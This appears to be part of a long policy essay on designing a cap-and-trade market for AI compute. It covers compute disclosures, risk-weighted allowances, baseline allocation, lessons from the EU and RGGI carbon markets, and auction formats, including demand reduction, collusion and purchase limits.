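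A cap on research would cover the experiments that a training threshold misses. This gap is large, since most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to neither inference nor final training runs, according to *Epoch AI's Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. The cap could cover all research that makes models more capable, as Larsen and Dean propose. The think tank IFP suggests a narrower version that would cover only the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks.

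It is hard to decide what counts as safety research. Lifland and colleagues expect most research to mix safety and capabilities work, and companies know far more about their own research than a regulator does. Their proposed minimum for safety research therefore requires companies to publish the results. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would pay the full cost of work that its rivals could use for free. Lifland and colleagues would start with a small share, perhaps 5 percent, in case all of it went to capabilities anyway.

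Inference for customers is easier to identify because it produces account and payment records. But the AI agents that carry out a company's own research also run on inference, so the rule would have to specify outside customers. The same chips can serve customers and run experiments on the same day, so a regulator that wants to cap one of these uses needs a record of both.

### Verified disclosures

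In November 2026, Lifland proposed that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that almost any limit on AI research short of shutting off the chips would need such a system, because auditors must be able to account for all of a company's chips, including those the limit does not cover. A week later, Larsen and Dean described how the reporting system could work.

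The company would first log every job, recording its chip-hours, chip type, time, and the person or account responsible. An entry for a research job would also include the code and data, and link to any jobs or AI agents it started. An entry for inference would also include the model, the amount of text, and whether the results were used for training.

Next, the company would convert the chip-hours into H100-equivalents and have AI and human reviewers sort the jobs. Work that served both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities. The company would also estimate its idle compute, including spare chips and new equipment not yet in use.

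It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its conversion rates, its estimated error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities research. Larsen and Dean want false reports to carry real legal liability, for example by making them part of a company's financial disclosures. Finally, an outside auditor would verify the report. Their sample disclosure looks like this:

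| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Serving customers, with the results also used for training | 2% |

This company would need allowances for all its compute under a cap on installed capacity, for about two thirds of it under a cap on capabilities research, and for about a fifth under a cap on consumer inference.

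Larsen and Dean do not think the basic version of their method is reliable enough to enforce a slowdown, because enforcement would give companies much more to gain from a favorable count. They estimate that more robust auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure, but such a system does not exist yet. If the 6 percent refers to a company's total compute, the true figure for capabilities research in the sample could be from 58 to 70 percent, which is precise enough to show where most of the compute goes. But if a cap allowed only 15 percent, a company could use 21 percent and still appear to comply.

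An error of that size could also hide a shortage or a stockpile. If every developer in the invented market understated its use by 6 percent of the allowances it needs each year, the total error would be 60 allowances, more than the 50 the fund needed to withhold to leave the developers short.

Publishing the reports could create a problem, because each developer would learn roughly how many allowances its rivals need. Lifland considers public disclosure less essential than the audit. In a compute market, companies could report in full to the regulator, which would publish only industry totals.

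### Are units of compute interchangeable?

A carbon regulator can ignore who sells to whom, because a ton does the same harm wherever a company emits it. But 10²⁷ FLOP of compute could go into one large training run or a thousand runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, and the risks may be very different.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* gives a model's error as *x*⁻ᵏ, where *x* is the compute used to train it. If *k* is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, using a thousand times as much compute in a single run halves the error. Dividing that compute among a thousand separate small runs produces a thousand models, each with the original error.

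Trade can increase the danger without changing total compute. Suppose that the danger from a run rises with the square of its size. Two developers plan runs of 100 units each, for a total danger of 2 × 100² = 20,000. If one sells its allowances to the other, which then does a single run of 200 units, the danger doubles to 200² = 40,000. Nobody knows whether danger rises this fast, but the same problem arises whenever doubling a run more than doubles its danger.

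The size of a run is not a complete guide to risk either. A thousand small experiments might lead to the discovery that makes the next large model dangerous. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, argue that a small model in a sensitive setting can do at least as much harm as a large general-purpose one. They would regulate how people use AI and what data developers train it on.

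Interchangeable allowances are less of a problem if the goal is to save energy, though a company that runs on hydropower pollutes less than one that runs on coal. *AI Cap-and-Trade* can account for this with an "assistance factor," which gives some companies more free allowances than others. This rewards cleaner power when the regulator hands out allowances, but once companies trade them, an allowance permits the same amount of computing whether the data center runs on hydropower or coal.

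### Risk weights

Christoph's answer is to keep a single market but vary how many allowances each developer needs:

allowances needed = compute used × risk weight

A developer with strong safeguards might have a weight of 0.8 and need 80 allowances for 100 units of compute. One with weak safeguards might have a weight of 1.5 and need 150. At $3 million per allowance, the first would pay $240 million and the second $450 million. The second could save $210 million on allowances by improving its safeguards enough to earn the lower weight, which gives it a much stronger incentive to do so than a voluntary promise would.

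The cap would then limit weighted compute, so the total compute permitted would depend on developers' weights. If every developer had a weight of 0.8, 1,000 allowances would permit 1,250 units of compute, and at 1.5 they would permit only 667. The scheme is meant to work this way, provided that the weights are right.

Christoph would base the weights on independent evaluations but leaves open who would convert those evaluations into numbers. *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a limit on risk that could serve as a model. Several outside assessors would get the same access to a company as its employees have, and the regulator would average their estimates. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies would press the assessors for favorable results, and that a hostile government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. A plain compute limit is harder to misuse in this way because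 it applies to every company equally.

Compute alone would not be enough to set the weights. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, less direct than a model's capabilities, and argues that compute thresholds should not be a direct input to high-stakes decisions.

Trade would keep errors in the weights from cancelling out, because it would move allowances toward developers whose weights were too low. Suppose that two developers are equally risky and both deserve a weight of 1, but the assessors give one 0.8 and the other 1.2, so that the average is still correct. If each has 100 allowances, they can use 125 and 83 units of compute, a total of 208, which is close to the intended 200. But an allowance permits 1.25 units for the first developer and only 0.83 for the second. If a unit of compute is worth $3 million to both, the first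 will pay up to $3.75 million for an allowance and the second will sell for anything above $2.5 million. Once the first has bought them all, the 200 allowances permit 250 units, 25 percent more risk than the regulator intended.

Christoph compares the weights to those in banking, where regulators require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. The comparison supports the idea that a rough weight can be better than none. But bank regulators can check their weights against many years of loan defaults, while AI regulators have no comparable record of disasters.

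Another difficulty is that a developer needs its allowances before a training run, but nobody can fully evaluate the model until afterward. If the regulator sets a provisional weight of 0.8 and may later raise it to 1.5, a cautious developer planning to use 100 units of compute would buy 150 allowances instead of 80. The extra 70 would look like a stockpile, even though the developer bought them only in case its weight rose.

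A weight based on safeguards also doesn't limit the size of a run, since a developer with a weight of 0.8 could still use all its allowances on one enormous model. The weight could rise with the size of the run, but that would bring back the incentive to split work. A separate ceiling on each run, with trade allowed only below it, would be simpler. The regulator could also issue a special class of allowance for the largest runs, but only the few developers capable of such runs would need to buy them.

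## Setting the cap and the baseline

A baseline is a record or forecast of how much compute firms use. A regulator would need one to set the cap, divide any free allowances among firms, and estimate each firm's need. Without that estimate, it cannot tell whether a firm is stockpiling. One set of figures could serve all three purposes, but an error that makes the figures useless for one may not affect another.

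In the invented market, developer A needs 350 allowances and developer B needs 250. If the regulator expects each to need 300, the cap of 1,000 is still correct. With free allocation, A has to buy 50 allowances from B for $150 million, at $3 million each, but both firms can do all the computing they planned. But the wrong forecasts make A's purchase look like stockpiling, and B could keep 50 allowances it does not need without attracting attention. If the regulator instead overestimates every developer's need by 10 percent, each gets the right share of a cap that is 100 allowances too high, and allowances are worth almost nothing.

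### Shares based on past use

*AI Cap-and-Trade* describes two rules that carbon regulators use to give out free allowances. The simpler one, grandfathering, is

A = γH

Here A is the number of allowances a firm receives, H is its past use, and γ is a reduction factor between 0 and 1. A firm that used 100 units a year gets 90 allowances if γ is 0.9.

Basing allowances on past use works reasonably well in industries that change slowly. But the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Take a developer that used 10 units two years ago and 30 last year, and needs 90 this year. Its average for the last two years is 20, so even with γ = 1 it gets allowances for only 22 percent of its present use. A firm that used 90 units every year gets allowances for 100 percent. To cover the growing firm's use, γ would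 have to be 4.5, and the steady firm would then receive 405 allowances.

The regulator could also set the right total but divide it badly. If it issues the 180 allowances these two firms need but divides them in proportion to past use, the growing firm gets 33 and the other gets 147. The growing firm then has to buy 57 from the other for about $170 million.

OpenAI would have done even worse. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts its capacity at 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. A baseline averaging the first two figures would have equaled only 14 percent of the third. A shorter baseline helps, but a firm whose compute grows steadily and triples every year would still get allowances for only 48 percent of its next year's use from a baseline covering the latest three months.

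Firms also grow at different rates. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If their compute use had grown at those rates and was now equal, a two-year baseline would give Anthropic 30 percent fewer allowances than OpenAI.

### Shares based on output

The second rule is benchmarking:

A = O × B × C

O is the firm's output, B is the benchmark (the allowances an efficient producer needs per unit of output), and C is the assistance factor, which is normally 1. With a benchmark of 1.5 allowances per ton, a steel mill that makes a million tons receives 1.5 million allowances. If it emits 2 tons of carbon dioxide per ton of steel, it must buy another 500,000. California has set benchmarks at 90 percent of average efficiency, while the EU bases its benchmarks on the most efficient 10 percent of producers.

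*AI Cap-and-Trade* prefers this rule, but counts an AI company's output in operations and sets the benchmark in watts per operation. If E is the power that a company actually needs per operation, its allowances let it perform

F = A/E = O × B × C / E

operations. For a company exactly at the benchmark, E equals B, and with C = 1 the formula reduces to F = O. The company may do exactly as much computing as it already does. One that needs 20 percent less power per operation may do 25 percent more, and if a company triples its computing, its allowances triple too.

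The regulator therefore never fixes a total. The paper distinguishes cap and trade from credit programs, in which firms earn credits by beating a baseline and total emissions can keep growing, but its own scheme behaves more like a credit program. If B and every company's E both fall by a fifth, their ratio stays the same and so does the permitted computing. The paper nevertheless predicts that the benchmark will fall as companies become more efficient, and that the total number of operations will fall with it.

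The rule rewards efficient hardware, because a company that beats the benchmark has allowances to sell, but it doesn't reward better software. If a company finds a way to answer each question with half as many operations, its output as the rule measures it also halves, so its allocation falls along with its need for allowances. DeepSeek's savings, which the paper presents as a model, came largely from software improvements of this kind.

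The paper also mentions the EU's practice of measuring output as a two-year rolling average and adjusting allocations when that average changes by 15 percent. This would restrict growing companies, but for the wrong reason, since the average lags behind their growth. A company at the benchmark that tripled its computing every year would again receive allowances for only 22 percent of its present use. It would have to be 4.5 times as efficient as the benchmark for its allocation to cover all of its use.

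A regulator could bring the total back down to the cap by cutting every allocation by the same proportion. If the formula produces 1,250 allowances and the cap is 1,000, each company gets 80 percent of its formula amount. The regulator could also count something customers want, such as answers, instead of operations. But a chatbot's reply to a greeting and an agent's day of programming are very different products, so the regulator would need many benchmarks. Companies would also have reason to inflate whatever it counted.

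### Inflated records, new firms and bursts of training

Any rule that rewards past use gives firms a reason to use more before the baseline is final. With a two-year baseline, one extra unit in either year raises the average by half a unit. If a firm receives γ = 0.9 allowances per unit of baseline each year and the regulator keeps the same baseline for five years, that extra unit earns the firm 0.45 allowances a year, or 2.25 in all. At $3 million per allowance, these are worth $6.75 million, so the firm would profit from using the extra unit on a useless job that cost less than that.

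Updating the baseline every year creates a similar incentive that never ends. A unit of compute used today requires one allowance but brings back 0.45 of an allowance in each of the next two years. If the price stays at $3 million, the net cost of using an allowance is only $300,000, so the price barely discourages computing.

The usual defense is to choose baseline years that ended before anyone expected the scheme. This has a serious drawback for compute, because records of use go out of date so quickly. If the two baseline years ended a year earlier, the developer that triples its use every year would receive allowances for 7 percent of its present use instead of 22 percent. Audits are a partial alternative. The job logs that Larsen and Dean propose could expose meaningless work, but they would be less help against a developer that ran experiments it would otherwise have rejected as unpromising.

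New firms have the opposite problem, because grandfathering gives nothing to a firm with no history. EU governments set aside some allowances for new entrants in the first phase of their carbon market. A compute regulator could do the same, but would struggle to choose the amount. SpaceXAI, which started as xAI in 2023, had about a tenth of the combined compute of five leading developers by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. A reserve of 5 percent would have been too small for that entrant alone. The rules would also have to stop an established developer from drawing on the reserve through a new affiliate.

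Compute can change hands much faster than a power plant can. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If a regulator had allocated allowances based on use at the end of 2025, xAI would have received allowances for chips that Anthropic was about to use, and could have sold those allowances to Anthropic. Moving the baseline along with the chips would solve this case, but the regulator would need to know about every large rental contract.

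Large training runs cause a further mismatch, especially under a cap that covers only those runs. Consider a developer that needs 100 allowances in an ordinary year and 400 every third year, when it trains a new model. It last did so in year 3, and its allocation is the average of its use in the previous two years:

| Year | Need | Allocation | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 250 | +150 |
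| 5 | 100 | 250 | +150 |
| 6 | 400 | 100 | −300 |

Over the three years the allocation matches the need exactly, so a developer that can bank its surplus will have enough for the next run. But at the end of year 5 it holds 300 spare allowances, three times what it needs in an ordinary year, and a regulator that looked only at annual use would mistake them for a stockpile.

Real training schedules are also less regular than this. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes this partly to competition, which left too little time to scale up the later stages of training on a larger model. A forecast based on GPT-4.5 would have been too high, and a developer that had bought allowances for a larger run would have had some left over without intending to stockpile.

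### How quickly a cap goes out of date

Dividing the allowances well does not tell the regulator how many to issue. For that it needs to know how much compute firms would use without a cap, and the available growth rates vary with what is being counted:

| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| World stock of AI compute, 2025 | About 3× |
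| OpenAI's capacity, 2024 and 2025 | About 4× |
| Compute for the largest training runs | About 5× |

The first figure comes from Epoch AI, which found that sales grew about sixfold in 2023, and the last comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Small differences in these rates compound quickly. If a regulator had to set its cap three years ahead, growth of 2.5 times a year would imply a sixteenfold increase, and growth of four times a year a 64-fold increase.

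The baseline is uncertain because chips take time to install after they are sold. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million were running if the delay was three months, and 12 million if it was six. A cap based on sales would therefore have been 25 to 67 percent higher than the compute in operation.

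A regulator that wants to slow AI down need not raise the cap as demand grows, but it does have to know how severe the cap is. If demand triples each year, a cap frozen at today's level leaves firms with a third of the compute they want after one year and a ninth after two.

At the same time, a frozen cap permits more capable models every year, because developers keep finding better algorithms and training data. Researchers combine the two effects in a measure called effective compute:

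effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no change to 50-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. At the sixfold rate, the regulator would have to cut a cap of 1,000 units to 167 after one year and 28 after two to keep the achievable level of ability constant. At the ends of Epoch AI's range, the cap after one year would be 500 or 20. By comparison, RGGI's planned cuts to its carbon cap from 2027 to 2037 average about 18 percent a year.

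A strict cap might itself slow these gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older language models with modern ones and found that the improvement in efficiency depended heavily on scale. In one comparison, the modern design was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. Some of the measured progress therefore came from using more compute, which made the better design pay off, rather than from new ideas. If that pattern continues, developers who cannot make their runs larger will see smaller gains in efficiency.

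However, the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ operations, and the paper extrapolated from there to 10²³. A recent result also suggests that large savings don't require an enormous run. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the startup Magic, describes matching DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the operations, or roughly half of what GPT-3 needed for pre-training. Savings also differ greatly between companies, so two developers with the same number of allowances could end up with very different models.

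Progress may not stay steady enough for a fixed schedule of cuts. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, shows a steep acceleration in the company's pre-training results this year and says an avalanche of further advances could come as soon as 2027. It suggests that developers observe common limits, based partly on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text), until they can monitor AI behavior better. Such limits would directly account for better algorithms, but companies cannot divide perplexity into units and sell it. Perplexity would be more useful to a compute regulator as a signal to tighten the cap, though an incomplete one, since OpenAI acknowledges that it misses the gains from reasoning and is hard to compare between companies that use different data.

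### The EU's first caps

The EU's carbon market opened in 2005 without reliable emissions data. Governments based the first caps on estimates, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *EU Emissions Trading System*. This first phase ran until the end of 2007, and the Egmont Institute (2013) blames its design faults on the lack of verified data and on fears among governments and industry about the cost.

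Verified emissions figures for 2005 appeared in the spring of 2006. Ellerman and Buchner (2006), in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, counted 2,087.9 million allowances for the year against 2,006.6 million tons of emissions, a surplus of 3.9 percent. Traders had expected allowances to be much scarcer. An allowance cost €29.20 on Monday, 24 April. The Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced surpluses the next day, other governments followed, and by Friday the price had fallen to €13.35.

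The total exceeded the year's emissions by only 4 percent, but the allocations to individual countries were much less accurate. British installations emitted 18 percent more than their allocation, while Lithuanian ones needed only about half of theirs. A nearly correct cap could therefore still be badly divided, although some of the British shortfall may have come from high gas prices or unexpectedly strong output.

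A surplus can arise because governments issued too many allowances or because firms cut their emissions in order to sell allowances. Ellerman and Buchner would call it over-allocation only if firms received more than they would have emitted without the scheme. Comparing a firm's allocation with its emissions does not distinguish the two cases. Anderson, Di Maria and Convery (2009), in *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS*, estimated what each country would have emitted without the scheme and found both over-allocation and real cuts. A compute regulator would have the same problem with a developer that had allowances left over, since the developer might have received too many or learned to train its models with less compute.

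Governments later replaced the estimates with recorded emissions. From 2013 a single EU-wide cap also replaced separate national totals, and auctioning became the standard way to issue allowances. Accurate records of past emissions make it easier to divide allowances fairly, but they do not predict demand. Another surplus had still built up, reaching 2.1 billion allowances by January 2013, according to the Environmental Defense Fund (2015). A recession had reduced industrial output, and companies could also cover emissions with credits from projects in developing countries.

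For compute, the easiest precaution is to collect data before issuing any allowances. Larsen and Dean's reports could give a regulator a year of audited figures before trading began. Regular reports would also prevent a market shock like that of April 2006, because traders would learn about a surplus gradually.

### Would auctioning every allowance help?

If the regulator sold every allowance, it would not need a baseline to divide them. Firms would have no reason to inflate their records, because no allowances would be free. New developers would buy on the same terms as old ones, and a developer planning a large run could buy more that year. The main drawback is that firms might move abroad to avoid paying.

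The regulator would still have to decide how many allowances to sell. An auction can reveal a mistake early. Ellerman and Buchner point out that the first US auction of sulfur dioxide allowances showed that demand was much lower than expected. But auction results don't show how much compute is safe. A low price may mean that the cap is too loose, or that developers have found better algorithms and can build the same dangerous model with fewer allowances.

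Forecasts of each firm's need would matter even more, because any bidder could try to buy more than it needed. If the regulator based those forecasts on past use, firms would again have a reason to inflate their recorded use. A developer that wanted to hold 50 surplus allowances next year could use 50 units of compute on pointless jobs this year, and its purchase would look like ordinary demand.

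## Auctioning allowances to a few large bidders

An auction of compute allowances would have far fewer bidders than most carbon auctions. The invented market has five developers and one fund, whereas RGGI's March 2026 auction attracted 52 bidders, according to Potomac Economics' *Market Monitor Report for Auction 71* (2026). With so few bidders, a single large one can change the price for everyone.

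### Sealed bids and rising prices

RGGI and California both use sealed-bid auctions. The California Air Resources Board's *Auction Notice* (2026) required companies bidding in the 19 August auction to apply by 20 July and provide a financial guarantee by 7 August. On the day, they had three hours to submit their bids online in lots of 1,000 allowances.

The auctioneer then ranks the bids from the highest price down and accepts them until the allowances run out. Suppose that the regulator in the invented market sells all 1,000 allowances at once and receives these bids:

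| Bidder | Allowances | Bid per allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | $7 million | 250 |
| C | 200 | $6 million | 450 |
| B | 250 | $5.5 million | 700 |
| D | 120 | $5 million | 820 |
| E | 80 | $4.5 million | 900 |
| A | 100 | $4 million | 1,000 |
| F | 100 | $3 million | 1,100 |
| F | 100 | $2 million | 1,200 |

The first six bids use up the supply, so the developers get all they need and the fund, F, gets nothing. In a uniform-price auction, every winner pays the same price. The researchers who advised RGGI recommended setting that price at the highest rejected bid, according to Resources for the Future's *Auction Design for Selling CO2 Emission Allowances*. Here the highest rejected bid is F's, at $3 million, so A pays $3 million even for the allowances it valued at $7 million.

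This rule encourages small bidders to bid what an allowance is worth to them, because their bids affect whether they win but rarely what they pay. In a discriminatory auction, each winner pays its own bid, so bidders try to guess the lowest price that will win.

In each round of an ascending clock auction, the auctioneer announces a price and the bidders state how many allowances they want. The price rises each round until they want no more than the supply. At $1.5 million, the bidders in the table would ask for 1,200 allowances. At $2.5 million they would ask for 1,100, and at $3.5 million F would drop out, leaving 1,000. If bidders may also state the exact price, between one round's price and the next, at which they would cut their request, the auctioneer can set the final price at $3 million. An activity rule forbids bidders to ask for more as the price rises, so they can't hide their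 demand until the last round.

The economist Peter Cramton argued for a clock auction in comments that two electricity grid operators, ISO New England and NYISO (2007), sent to RGGI. This format lets bidders learn from one another's demand during the auction. That would appeal to developers in a new compute market, who would have no past prices to guide them.

### Why a large buyer would ask for less than it wants

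Developer A gains $4 million on each of its first 250 allowances, which it values at $7 million and buys for $3 million. It gains $1 million on each of the last 100, for a total gain of $1,100 million.

Now suppose A leaves out its bid for the last 100. F's first bid wins them, F's second bid becomes the highest rejected one, and the price falls to $2 million. A gains $5 million on each of its 250 allowances, for a total of $1,250 million. It gives up a gain of $100 million on the 100 allowances it no longer wins, but saves $250 million on the rest. The regulator's revenue drops from $3 billion to $2 billion.

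Economists call this demand reduction. It pays when

allowances still bought × fall in price > allowances given up × gain on each

For A, this is 250 × $1 million against 100 × $1 million. A small bidder has much less to gain. If E cut its request from 80 to 40, F would win 40 allowances, but the other 60 in F's first bid would still go unfilled, so the price would stay at $3 million and E would be $60 million worse off.

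Even A takes a risk in a sealed-bid auction. If F's first bid had been for 150 allowances, the price would have stayed at $3 million and A would have lost $100 million. A clock auction removes much of this risk if the auctioneer announces the excess demand after each round. After the round at $2.5 million, A learns that the bidders want 100 allowances too many. It can then drop its own last 100 and end the auction at that price, for a gain of $1,125 million, which is $25 million more than if it had stayed in.

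In 2004, Virginia sold permits to emit nitrogen oxides in a clock auction and kept the excess demand secret. *Collusion in Auctions for Emission Permits* (Burtraw, Goeree and colleagues, 2009) reports that one large bidder reduced its request little by little late in the auction, apparently to find the point at which the clock would stop. The paper suggests that the bidder would have ended the auction sooner if it had known the excess demand.

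### The experiments behind RGGI's design

Holt, Shobe and colleagues (2007), in *Auction Design for Selling CO2 Emission Allowances*, tested several auction formats in the laboratory before RGGI held its first sale. A draft report by the same team (Burtraw, Goeree and colleagues, 2007) describes the first series of experiments. Twelve students at a time played power companies bidding for 60 permits. Half needed one permit for each unit of production, like a gas plant, and half needed two, like a coal plant. Each unit sold for $12 in laboratory money, so a gas plant with costs of $6 per unit valued a permit at $6, while a coal plant with the same costs valued each of its two permits at $3.

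The formats performed about equally well. If every permit had sold at the competitive price, at which honest bidders would want exactly the number on sale, the seller would have collected 79 percent of the permits' maximum value. The seller collected 76 and 77 percent in the two sealed-bid formats and 71 percent in the clock auction. The draft suggested a clock auction ending in a sealed round for the first sale of each vintage, but the final report recommended sealed bids throughout.

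A second series, which Burtraw and colleagues published in 2009, was closer to a compute market. Six bidders competed for 30 permits in 12 auctions in a row. They could bank permits, trade them after each auction, and in half of the sessions discuss their plans in a chat room. The lowest permitted bid was $2.00, and the competitive price averaged $3.60. The average prices were:

| Format | Auction price without chat | Auction price with chat | Resale price with chat |
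|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bid, uniform price | $3.21 | $2.66 | $2.86 |
| Sealed bid, discriminatory | $3.11 | $2.86 | $2.74 |
| Ascending clock | $2.75 | $2.31 | $2.96 |

Even without chat, bidders in the uniform-price auctions paid 11 percent less than the competitive price, and those in the clock auctions paid 24 percent less. With chat, the discounts grew to 26 and 36 percent. Judging by the chat logs, the discounts were largest in the clock auctions partly because bidders there had to agree only on quantities, while those in a sealed-bid auction had to agree on prices as well.

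When bidders could chat, 38 percent of the clock auctions ended at the minimum price. *Addendum* (Holt, Shobe and colleagues, 2008) had earlier reported two thirds, from half as many auctions, so some groups probably colluded much better than others. The second series also changed several conditions at once, so it does not prove that having fewer bidders lowered prices.

Goeree, Offerman and Sloof found a similar result in an even smaller experiment, in which three bidders competed for six units without talking to one another. Holt and colleagues report that average revenue was 151 in the discriminatory auction and 40 in the clock auction.

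Cramton objected that bidders in the clock auctions of RGGI's experiments weren't told the excess demand, which helps them find the right price. Holt and colleagues then ran a test in which demand jumped without warning halfway through a series of six auctions. The clock auction followed the jump no better when bidders knew the excess demand, and neither version did better than the sealed-bid, uniform-price auction. The discriminatory auction followed the jump badly, according to Holt, Shobe and colleagues' slides (2008). These results matter for compute because a new product could raise demand just as suddenly.

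Cramton also thought collusion unlikely in RGGI. RGGI chose sealed bids and a uniform price, but kept the option of switching to an ascending auction later, according to Knowledge Problem's *Rggi Picks Uniform-Price Sealed-Bid Auction Design*. Collusion is harder to dismiss in a compute market with five developers, so the case for sealed bids is stronger there.

### Minimum prices and reserves of extra allowances

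A reserve price, the lowest bid that the auctioneer will accept, limits what bidders can gain by holding back. In the example, a reserve price of $2.6 million would remove A's incentive to hold back. If A dropped its last 100 allowances, it would pay $2.6 million for each of the other 250 and gain $1,100 million, the same as if it had bid honestly. With a higher reserve price, A would gain less by holding back than by bidding honestly.

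California's reserve price visibly affected its February 2026 carbon auction. The auction cleared at the $27.94 minimum, and buyers left about 4 percent of the advance allowances unsold, according to E&E News' *Prices sag in California’s latest carbon auction*.

A new market has no past prices on which to base a reserve price. Cramton suggested setting it at 10 percent of the expected price at first, then gradually raising it to 50 percent of a running average of past prices. If that average was $3 million, the reserve price would never exceed $1.5 million, which is too low to stop A from holding back. Under Cramton's proposal, the regulator would also offer only 80 percent of the planned allowances at the reserve price and release the rest as the price rose, so a bidder that pushed the price down far enough would have fewer allowances to buy.

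RGGI keeps extra allowances in a cost containment reserve, which go on sale at a trigger price. In March 2026, bidders sought more allowances at prices above the $18.22 trigger than the 18.2 million on offer. RGGI released the year's entire reserve of 7.8 million allowances and bidders bought them all, but the price still reached $24.99. No reserve allowances were left for the next auction in June, according to Potomac Economics' *Market Monitor Report for Auction 72* (2026).

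In a compute market, the same rule would give the extra allowances to whoever bid highest in the first expensive auction, whether or not they needed them. California sells its reserve separately at fixed prices, which the California Code of Regulations set at $41.40 and $53.20 in 2021 and raises each year by 5 percent plus inflation. A compute regulator could hold a similar sale and admit only developers that were short of allowances. If the cap is for safety, though, releasing extra allowances may be a bad idea at any price, because the auction price may have jumped when developers found something powerful to do with their compute.

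RGGI also has an emissions containment reserve, which works in the opposite direction. It sets a minimum price for part of the supply, so that states sell fewer allowances when demand is weak. Burtraw, Holt and colleagues (2017) studied this design in *Expanding the Toolkit*. For 2026, the Code of Massachusetts Regulations places about 1 million of the state's RGGI allowances in the reserve. The idea suits compute well because a regulator concerned about safety would want to sell fewer allowances when the price is low, whether the cause is a loose cap or better algorithms.

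### How often to sell, and how far ahead

RGGI's advisers recommended auctions every three months. Selling more often would help a developer whose needs changed suddenly, but frequent auctions give bidders more chances to learn to cooperate. Burtraw and colleagues list a long series of auctions among the conditions that favor collusion.

The advisers also recommended selling some allowances four years before their vintage year, so that power companies could plan their investments. California sells some three years ahead. Its August auction offered 6.5 million allowances for 2029 and 49.0 million for current use. Advance sales of compute allowances would let a developer fix part of the cost of a future training run. But demand may triple every year, and the regulator might not know three years ahead what cap it will want. Selling one year ahead, as Massachusetts does, would be safer.

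When each vintage is auctioned separately, a later vintage can sell for more than an earlier one. If companies can bank allowances, the earlier vintage is worth at least as much, because its owner can use it sooner or save it. But a company that would accept either has to guess which auction will be cheaper. Holt and colleagues give an example in which the earlier vintage sells for $1 and the later one for $4. They propose pooling the bids and treating each bid for the later vintage as a bid for either, which changes the prices in the example to $3 for the earlier vintage and $2 for the later one. With only five developers in the market, one wrong guess could move the price of a whole vintage, so a compute regulator would have good reason to pool the bids.

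### Purchase limits

RGGI limits each bidder to 25 percent of the allowances in an auction. The Code of Massachusetts Regulations counts affiliates and agents toward this limit and calculates it without the extra allowances from the cost containment reserve. The limit seems to have constrained the largest buyer in March 2026, which won 4,558,000 allowances, almost exactly a quarter of the initial offering.

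In the invented market, this limit would leave A 100 allowances short, because it needs 350 but may buy only 250. With the bids in the table, F would win the other 100 and the price would fall to $2 million, just as if A had deliberately bid for fewer. The rule is meant to limit the power of large buyers, but here it would let F, a fund, charge A, the largest developer, nearly $4 million for each allowance it still needs.

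A limit of 35 percent would let A buy everything it needs, but three bidders could take the whole supply. RGGI's advisers had recommended 33 percent. At that limit, three bidders could take 990 of the 1,000 allowances, and A would still be 20 short. Even under the 25 percent limit, B, C, D and E could buy 250 each and leave A with nothing.

The regulator could instead base each developer's limit on its expected need and set a low limit for firms with no obligation to surrender allowances. California has a low limit of this second kind. *Auction purchase limit definition*, an undated guide to the state's rules, gives a limit of 4 percent for participants outside certain named groups, though in advance auctions everyone may buy up to 25 percent. If developers could buy 110 percent of their expected need and funds could buy 4 percent of the supply, the limits would be:

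| Bidder | Expected need | Limit at 25 percent of supply | Limit based on need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 350 | 250 | 385 |
| B | 250 | 250 | 275 |
| C | 200 | 250 | 220 |
| D | 120 | 250 | 132 |
| E | 80 | 250 | 88 |
| F | 0 | 250 | 40 |

If all the other bidders bought as much as they could, A would still get 245 allowances. The largest surplus E could build up in one auction would fall from 170 to 8. But this approach depends on good forecasts, and developers would have a reason to exaggerate their needs. Several unrelated funds could also buy 40 each, so the regulator might need to limit their combined purchases.

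A stricter option is to exclude funds. Holt and colleagues' 2007 experiments included auctions open only to power companies, to test whether excluding other bidders reduced the effect of hoarding. But funds also provide competition. In the example, the developers pay $3 million because F bids that much. Without F, the developers would want exactly the 1,000 allowances on sale, so every bid would win and the price would drop to the regulator's minimum.

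Purchase limits can also force developers to buy early. Suppose the regulator sells 250 allowances every three months and limits each bidder to 25 percent of them, and a developer needs 200 for a training run. It can buy only 62 in each auction, so it has to buy in four auctions, starting nine months before the run. After the third, it will have 186 allowances and no run under way, which looks very much like stockpiling. A real stockpiler could buy up to the limit in every auction, so the regulator would need a holding limit as well.

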